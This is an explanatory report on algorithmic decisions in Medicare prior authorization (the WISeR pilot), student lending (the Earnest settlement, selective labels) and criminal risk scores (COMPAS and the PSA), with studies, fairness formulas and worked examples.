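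BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Industry Watch Alert* lists the six private companies that carry out the reviews: Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows a company to use AI to approve a request, but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Under the same rules, a doctor who does not ask for approval can still treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

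Vendors earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from the average regional cost $B$ of the treatment. CMS then applies a discount $d$ for the share of claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, the vendor's percentage $s$ and a quality adjustment $q$:

$$\text{payment}=B\,(1-d)\,s\,q.$$

The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) puts the vendor's percentage at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At 20%, the vendor would earn $1,940 for refusing a $10,000 treatment with a 3% discount and nothing for approving it. EFF sued CMS for records about the pilot. In September 2026, EFF reported that a guide in those records shows low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%. After a 10% cut, the vendor would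 still earn $1,746.

CMS takes the money back if the doctor successfully appeals, and pays nothing if the vendor approves a resubmitted request. These rules restrain vendors, but only when someone contests the refusal. Otherwise, the payment formula counts the refused treatment as a saving, whether or not the patient needed it. If a vendor also trained its AI on past decisions, the same cases would be labelled as unnecessary care in the training data. That, too, is an inference, since little is public about what data the vendors use. But as evidence for the technology, CMS's application document cites a model for spinal surgery requests that agreed closely with a group of physicians reviewing the same cases, which is a proxy for being right about what the patient needs.

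### Delays and denials in the pilot

The best evidence of problems comes from CMS's letters to vendors, which the EFF lawsuit made public. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes warnings CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old, though the limit was three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the program's guidance.

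The records also include a request that waited 83 days for an answer. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that the findings behind this requirement were about missed deadlines, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

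Much of the delay had ordinary causes. Innovaccer warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start.

Patients have nonetheless waited in pain. Hanson also reports an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to gain approval. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old whose doctors asked three times for a steroid injection as part of a back procedure. Each request failed, and Magnuson was outraged to learn that AI had made the decision. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed all three refusals, so the AI may have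 been only part of the reason for them.

This evidence does not establish how many refusals were wrong. A high refusal rate could reflect either wrongful refusals or real overuse, because CMS chose treatments it suspected doctors of overusing. As Hanson points out, the letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

### CMS's defence

CMS argues that unnecessary treatment also harms patients. Its application document cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician. CMS also audits decisions. It argues that the payment method gives vendors a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they pay for every repeat review and receive at most one payment per patient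 for a given treatment.

Its evidence from earlier programs is mixed in quality. After Medicare began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million to $35 million. This shows that prior authorization reduces spending, but not that the procedures patients no longer received were unnecessary. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips is more persuasive because it looked at what happened to patients, and found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

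However, that program did not pay private companies for refusals as WISeR does, and the document describes the evidence for using AI in such reviews as "nascent". CMS plans to monitor hospital stays, deaths and the use of alternative treatments under WISeR. The results could reveal harm that appeals miss, especially if CMS compares patients whose requests were refused with similar patients in other states.

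### Rules on AI in coverage reviews

Federal and state rules already address the central complaint against nH Predict. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use algorithms to help make coverage decisions but must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances. A California law passed that year requires a physician or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars insurers from letting AI refuse the care. Congress was considering broader AI legislation when the health policy group KFF reviewed such protections in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

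These rules govern who makes the decision and on what basis, but staff targets or how a reviewer is paid can also put pressure on the decision. Prior authorization laws generally restrict pay that depends on coverage decisions, and a law firm's guide, *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, describes WISeR's payment method as a departure from those laws. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before the pilot took effect.

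Congress has not stopped WISeR, the Medicare prior authorization pilot. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted along party lines in July against ending it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress passed a temporary spending law that left it running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the pilot's funding.

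## A student-loan model trained on past human decisions

A lender cannot observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. To automate its decisions, it can train a model to copy its staff's past approvals or train it on the repayment records of the people they approved. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell alleged that the student-loan company Earnest had built models on arbitrary human decisions. Her office announced a $2.5 million settlement on July 10, 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*).

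### The Earnest settlement

Earnest mainly makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. Its software applied automatic rejection rules, then calculated a score and used it to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a process that left much to individual staff. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the score, although written policy required senior approval. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount even when the rate based on the score was higher, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Staff had no set way of recording why they made an exception.

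The refinancing model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose expecting them to predict default. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, which it launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the training labels were Earnest's decisions about earlier applicants, whether or not those decisions were sound.

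Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model included the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often loans associated with a college end in default. According to the Attorney General, it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms. The rate is based on other people who attended the same college, so two graduates with identical incomes and debts could get different scores. The Attorney General also challenged a rule, in force until June 2023, that rejected anyone without at least a green card before considering whether they could repay.

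Earnest had not tested its models, individual variables or underwriters' decisions for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy, but the compliance officer never received one. Rejected applicants would have struggled to notice a problem. Federal law entitles them to specific reasons, but Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a menu that sometimes left out the college-based variables, and they picked another reason when the true one was missing.

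Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and college rankings, drop the green-card rule, test its models every year and use interpretable models for lending decisions. It must also keep each application's inputs, score and outcome, including any later default. An auditor would need these records to check the models properly. The company denied the allegations and admitted no fault, and no court ruled on them. The settlement gives no figures for the gap in approvals, so readers cannot tell from it whether the models inherited, amplified or reduced the underwriters' bias.

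### What happens when a model copies approvals

An experiment with mortgage data gives a better idea of the size of the effect. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) used about two million American mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev, an economist at a federal bank regulator, randomly changed approvals to denials for Hispanic and Latino applicants until their denial rate doubled. He then trained a model on the altered decisions, without ethnicity as an input, and compared three ways of removing the bias.

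| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Other applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Training data with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Average of the predictions for each ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Most favorable of those predictions | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Regularizer penalizing the link with ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% |

The gap was 13.1 points in the training data and 10.9 points in the predictions of the model without ethnicity, so the model reproduced most of the bias. Features such as county, income and property type acted as proxies for ethnicity.

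The regularizer (a term in the training objective that penalizes an unwanted property) produced the smallest gap, but partly by making the model's predictions worse. Of all the methods, it identified the fewest applicants whom lenders had originally denied, and it wrongly denied the most non-Hispanic applicants. The averaging and most-favorable methods both train a model that includes ethnicity and then give the same prediction to any two people who differ only in ethnicity. They predicted the original decisions about as accurately as the model without ethnicity.

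These results depended on how the bias arose. When Tenev instead added denials in the neighborhoods with the largest Hispanic populations, the most-favorable method left about two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked much better. But to choose this method, a lender would have to know or guess that its staff had avoided certain neighborhoods, which is difficult if they never recorded their reasons.

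### Selective labels, with an example

Training on repayment avoids copying the underwriters' opinions, since the label records what borrowers did. But the refused applicants are missing from the data, a problem known as selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives 2012 figures for the online lender LendingClub: 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. Had everyone received a loan, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89%, if none had.

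Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants and are equally creditworthy. The lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. In the past, its underwriters lent to people in A with strong or middling credit files, but in B they lent only to those with strong files.

| Credit file | Applicants in each group | Share who would repay | What the lender observes in A | What the lender observes in B |
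|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Middling | 400 | 85% | 85% | Nothing |
| Weak | 300 | 60% | Nothing | Nothing |

The lender approved 70% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B. Of the 400 people in group B with middling files, 340 would have repaid. A model trained on past approvals, with features that reveal an applicant's group, would learn the double standard and keep the 40-point gap in approval rates.

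The outcome for a model trained on repayment depends on how it handles the missing entry for B. If its features reveal nothing about the group, it applies the 85% it learned from A to everyone with a middling file, and the gap disappears. If they reveal the group, perhaps through the applicant's college, the model has to extrapolate, and different methods will give different predictions. Some lenders fill in the missing entry by counting every refused applicant as a defaulter, so the model learns that people in B with middling files never repay.

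The lender does have some clues. People with strong files repay equally often in both groups, which suggests that people with middling files might too. Borrowers from B also repay more often overall (95% against 89%), which could mean they had to meet a higher standard. This second clue is unreliable, because B's borrowers would also repay more often if the lender treated both groups alike and B had more applicants with strong files.

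Retraining does not supply the missing information. If the model keeps refusing people in B with middling files, the next year's records will again contain none of them. The lender could retrain the model every year, find its predictions about its borrowers accurate each time, and never discover the 340 good customers it had turned away.

A gap can also grow by chance. Suppose the lender tries 20 loans in a small group whose true repayment rate is 85%. There is a 17% chance that fewer than 16 borrowers repay, which would put the observed rate below break-even. If the lender then stops lending to the group, it gets no more data that could correct the mistake. If it instead overestimates a group's repayment rate, it keeps lending, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate. With 400 trial loans, the chance of wrongly excluding the group is below 1%, so this error mainly harms groups with few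 borrowers.

### Finding out about refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data of this kind from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these randomly approved loans, compared with 39% of the loans approved in the usual way. Monedo's usual process was therefore screening out risky applicants, and a lender that assumed its refused applicants were just like its borrowers would have lost a lot of money.

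The Monedo figures also show why random lending is rare. A lender can limit the cost by sampling only borderline applicants, such as those in B with middling files, who would be profitable on average. The sample still has to be fairly large. With 100 loans and a true repayment rate of 85%, the margin of error is about seven points, so the result could easily fall below the 80% break-even rate. With 400 loans, the margin is about 3.5 points. The method also assumes that economic conditions stay similar until the results come in, which can take years for a student loan. Borrowers who default also bear some of the cost.

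Other remedies estimate the missing outcomes, which the credit industry calls reject inference. The simplest versions assume that, among applicants with the same recorded features $X$, those who were approved ($a=1$) and those who were refused ($a=0$) would repay equally often:

$$P(Y=1\mid X,\,a=1)=P(Y=1\mid X,\,a=0).$$

This is plausible if every decision followed a documented formula. It fails if underwriters relied on unrecorded factors, so the kind of discretion alleged at Earnest would undermine this remedy as well as bias the approvals.

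Kozodoi and colleagues tested ten ways of handling refused applicants on the random sample. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Counting all refusals as defaults produced the worst model, with an AUC of 0.67. Ignoring the refusals gave 0.80, and the researchers' own method, which estimates labels for only some refusals, gave 0.82. They conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve a model and that lenders have more to gain from evaluating their models properly. In their simulation, testing a model on previously approved borrowers produced an estimate that 1.4% of its approved loans would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was about 21%. In these tests, the researchers measured accuracy and did not compare demographic groups.

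Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, address group differences directly. Their method is for medical data in which doctors test some groups more than others and the records count everyone untested as healthy, much as a lender might count refused applicants as defaulters. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting the model to them. Let $t_i=1$ if person $i$ was tested, $\tilde y_i$ be the recorded result and $f(x_i)$ the model's prediction. The first step keeps real results and replaces missing ones with the current prediction:

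$$Q_i=t_i\,\tilde y_i+(1-t_i)\,f(x_i).$$

The second step refits the model, using $\hat t_i$, an estimate of how likely doctors were to test that person, and a measure of prediction error $L$:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i L\big(Q_i,\,f(x_i)\big)+Q_i\,L\big(\tilde y_i,\;f(x_i)\,\hat t_i\big).$$

The added term lowers predictions for untested people, with the largest reductions where testing was common. This offsets the advantage that frequently tested groups have because the records include more of their true cases.

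In one set of simulations, the method's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested people as healthy. A model trained only on tested people had a higher AUC, 0.815, but a larger gap in performance between groups. On hospital data about sepsis, the method was the most accurate of the realistic options, although three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between groups. Chang and Wiens did not test the method on loans.

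The method assumes that, after accounting for the other features, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. In the lending example, it would give people in B with middling files the 85% rate observed in A, which is correct only because the example assumes the groups are equally creditworthy. The method could not estimate a rate for people with weak files, because none of them received a loan in either group.

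*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the problem to repeated decisions that also change how applicants behave. It proves that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness in this setting and proposes using the model's confidence in its estimates to bound the gap between the true and observed disparities. In partly simulated tests, the resulting algorithm performed nearly as well as one given every true outcome.

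### Algorithms and human loan officers

Automated lending can also be fairer than human lending. Some of the best evidence comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided US government-guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Lenders bore no credit risk, so they had no financial reason to treat Black owners as riskier. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace sent to lenders almost at random. Conventional banks were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to similar firms with other owners, while highly automated online lenders showed no gap.

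Howell and colleagues also followed small banks that automated during the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate. The increase was larger in areas with more racial animus, which suggests that the software removed an opportunity to discriminate. The software handled tasks such as checking payroll documents and did not predict default, so the study is evidence for removing human discretion, not for training a model on past decisions.

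Research on mortgages is more divided. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a 2019 working paper by Bartlett and colleagues. In-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders rejected both equally often. But minority borrowers still paid more when an algorithm made the decision.

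*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) argues that racial bias by lenders now plays a much smaller role. It uses confidential data on credit scores, debts and the recommendations of government underwriting software, which cannot use race or neighborhood. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Comparing applicants with similar finances reduced the gap to about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

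The least strict lenders had almost no unexplained gap, so part of the remaining gap probably reflects risks missing from the data, such as low savings. Bhutta and colleagues criticize the later, published version of the Bartlett study for estimating denial gaps without accounting for credit scores. They found no clear evidence that online lenders had smaller unexplained gaps than other lenders. Unexplained differences in interest rates were also small, equivalent to $1 a month for Black borrowers and $2 for Hispanic borrowers on a $200,000 loan.

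In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) examined nearly all US mortgage applications. Racial and ethnic gaps in approval and price shrank when they accounted for creditworthiness, but remained economically meaningful.

A better prediction model may also affect approvals and prices differently. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarizes a 2022 study that found machine learning would expand mortgage credit overall but could widen differences in interest rates between racial groups. An audit of approvals alone would show an improvement.

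### Sparse credit records

The economists Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, which weakens comparisons that assume a score is equally accurate for everyone who has it. According to Stanford GSB, scores were about 10% less predictive for people in the bottom fifth of income than for those with higher incomes. Building models specifically for these groups barely helped. The main cause was the data, because these borrowers more often had few past loans or credit cards, and a single missed payment on a short record is hard to interpret.

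An imprecise score can harm good borrowers even if it is unbiased on average. Suppose half the people with sparse records would repay 95% of the time and the other half 60%, but nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups. A perfectly calibrated model gives them all a score of 77.5%, so a lender that requires 80% refuses everyone. With fuller records, the lender could have approved the half who would repay 95% of the time.

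Some people have no usable credit record. In June 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) corrected a widely cited estimate from 2015. The correction roughly halved the estimated number of adults with no credit record and raised the number whose record was too sparse or old to score by almost as much. The lenders' trade association AFSA reports in *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) that, under the corrected method, 2.7% of adults had no record in December 2020 and another 9.8% had one that could not be scored. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives similar totals of 7 million people with no record and 25 million with one that could not be scored.

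Selective labels help keep these records sparse. Someone refused for lack of a credit history loses a chance to build one, and may look just as uncertain to the next lender. Other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments, could break this cycle, but a lender would need to test any new variable for the kind of disparity that Earnest's use of college default rates allegedly caused.

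## The COMPAS reoffending score

Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. These scores share two data problems with lending models. Courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released, and they measure reoffending by new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant.

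The most disputed of these scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now called equivant, created in 1998. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risks of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. The reoffending score draws on factors such as criminal history, drug involvement and criminal associates, but not on race. According to Northpointe's guide, it predicts a new offense within two years. In the company's validation study, an offense counted only if it led to an arrest and charges.

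Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial. Courts elsewhere have used it in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this in 2016, provided that judges also receive warnings about the score's limitations. The formula is a trade secret, so defendants cannot check how it weighs their answers.

### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, compared Broward defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It counted defendants as flagged if they scored above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

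| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

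Northpointe replied with the figures in the last row. About six in ten flagged people of either race had a new arrest, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica, led by Anthony Flores, showed that the score was also calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to a defendant it wrongly classifies as a future criminal.

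Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but when ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, a larger ratio than before. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious mistake. The dataset contained too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. This also inflated the rearrest rate among flagged people, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its conclusion.

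Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, and the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

The table also shows bias amplification. The racial gap was 12 points in new arrests but 24 points in flags. The scores were roughly calibrated, so the extra 12 points came from the cut-off, as in the hospital example at the start.

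### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 people where half reoffend, it flags 300 of the 500 who reoffend. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags 200 people who do not reoffend, or 40% of the other 500.

In a second group of 1,000, only 300 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 others, which is 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and the score misses 40% of reoffenders. But a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

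Chouldechova expressed this relationship as a formula. If $p$ is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who do, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of $p$, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the score makes no mistakes. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

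*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. They can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true. The proof covers any way of assigning risk, so a judge who estimated risk without software would face the same conflict.

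These proofs show that some imbalance was unavoidable in Broward County, but they do not justify its size, which better prediction would reduce. If the score in the example flagged 90% of reoffenders and 90% of its flags were correct, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4% instead of 40% and 17%. COMPAS was far less accurate. When only one of two defendants would have a new arrest, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time.

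A court can also choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to match the White one, while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, would mean missing about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend. Allowing a modest difference in reliability can make the error rates much more balanced. There is a good case for accepting that difference where a flag can keep someone in jail before conviction, but the proofs do not settle whether a court should.

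### How well arrest stands in for crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured COMPAS against arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Arrest is therefore a proxy label for reoffending, and its errors may differ by race.

Black drug offenders appear more likely to be arrested than White drug offenders. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Arrests for these offenses depend heavily on where police look for them.

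Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as more reliable, because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. It calculated how often each type of crime led to an arrest, using incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

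| Offense | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every type of crime, though the gap was small for murder and rape. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

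Fogliato and Xiang's team offers two possible explanations: police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations. The data also omit unreported crimes and mostly list Hispanic people as White.

The direction of the label bias therefore depends on the offense. Arrest records probably overstate Black people's share of drug crime and may understate their share of robberies and assaults. Because so few reported rapes lead to an arrest, a score trained on arrests will also severely underestimate the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.

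### What biased arrest records do to the COMPAS dispute

The table below uses ProPublica's counts to show how much this could matter. It adds hypothetical reoffenders who escaped arrest, equal in number to 12% of the White defendants in one case and 12% of the Black defendants in the other. Their scores are assumed to be distributed like those of the reoffenders whom police arrested.

| | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White | Flagged people who reoffended, Black | Flagged people who reoffended, White |
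|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests as recorded | 45% | 23% | 63% | 59% |
| Extra White reoffenders | 45% | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| Extra Black reoffenders | 36% | 23% | 78% | 59% |

With the extra White reoffenders, both groups reoffend at the same rate of 51%. ProPublica's gap in false positive rates grows from 21 points to 29, and Northpointe's defense fails because flagged White defendants are much more likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. With the extra Black reoffenders, the gap shrinks to about 12 points, and the score appears to underestimate the risk from Black defendants. We can't tell from either side's figures which case is closer to the truth.

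In their 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues calculated how unrecorded reoffenders could change COMPAS's error rates and calibration, without assuming anything about those reoffenders' scores. When they assumed equal reoffending rates across races, most possible distributions of those scores gave larger racial gaps in error rates than the recorded data. Calibration was especially sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. If just 20 unrecorded White reoffenders all had a score of 8, COMPAS would fail a standard statistical test of calibration. With a more plausible spread of scores, it would take only 30.

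The researchers also built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if 7% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. In that case, a court that lowered White offenders' scores to correct it might create a bias.

### Judges with and without scores

The main argument for risk scores is that judges are less consistent and less accurate without them. Judges who receive similar cases release very different shares of defendants, so a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is on duty. Chouldechova criticizes COMPAS but cites a large literature in which statistical tools predict more accurately than professionals. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated from New York City records that following an algorithm's ranking could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without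 jailing more people, or reduce jailing by about 42% without more missed dates.

That estimate assumes that judges follow the algorithm, but they often do not. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes two kinds of natural experiment on this question. One compares decisions before and after a court adopts a score, and the other uses the random assignment of cases to judges.

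Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of a sentencing score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes. Judges responded to the score, but imprisonment and reoffending did not measurably fall, partly because judges were more lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. In Kentucky, which used its own pretrial score, Alex Albright found that judges overrode a recommendation against money bail more often for Black than for White defendants with the same moderate risk.

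Overriding a score can be wise if the judge has information the score leaves out. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this for a pretrial algorithm and found that 90% of judges did worse with their overrides than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness.

Utsav Bahl, Chad Topaz and colleagues reported in 2024 that the use of COMPAS in Broward County had reduced confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups.

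Results from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, are more encouraging. In 2014 the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a different tool from COMPAS. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) studied its effects. Arnold Ventures, which funded the tool, reports in *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* that the county used less money bail and released more people, with no increase in new crime or missed court dates. The county also changed other policies and trained its judges at the same time, so the score may not have caused these results.

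### The randomized trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in the first randomized trial of a risk score in a working court. The PSA rates a person's risk of committing a new crime and of missing a court date, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. It uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return that requires no payment.

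From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that nobody could manipulate this because a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and the prosecutors could not see which was next.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. The score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people rated 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. But outcomes changed little. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference well within chance. The trial also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates,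 days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would have behaved differently if the judge had made a different bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes by improving bail decisions.

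The trial also made it possible to measure whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, despite the problem of selective labels. Let $Y=0$ mean that a person would commit no new crime if given a signature bond, and $D=1$ that the judge imposes cash bail. Nobody observes $Y$ when $D=1$. But randomization makes the total share of people with $Y=0$ the same, on average, with the score ($P_1$) and without it ($P_0$), so

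$$P_1(Y=0,D=1)-P_0(Y=0,D=1)=P_0(Y=0,D=0)-P_1(Y=0,D=0).$$

The left side is the change in unnecessary bail, and the right side uses only data on people who received a signature bond. In Imai and colleagues' early published data, 53.1% of all cases with the score and 52.4% of all cases without it had a signature bond and no new crime. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points less common with the score. This difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

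*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 1,891 early cases and found no significant improvement in accuracy. It also estimated that following the PSA alone would have produced more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time.

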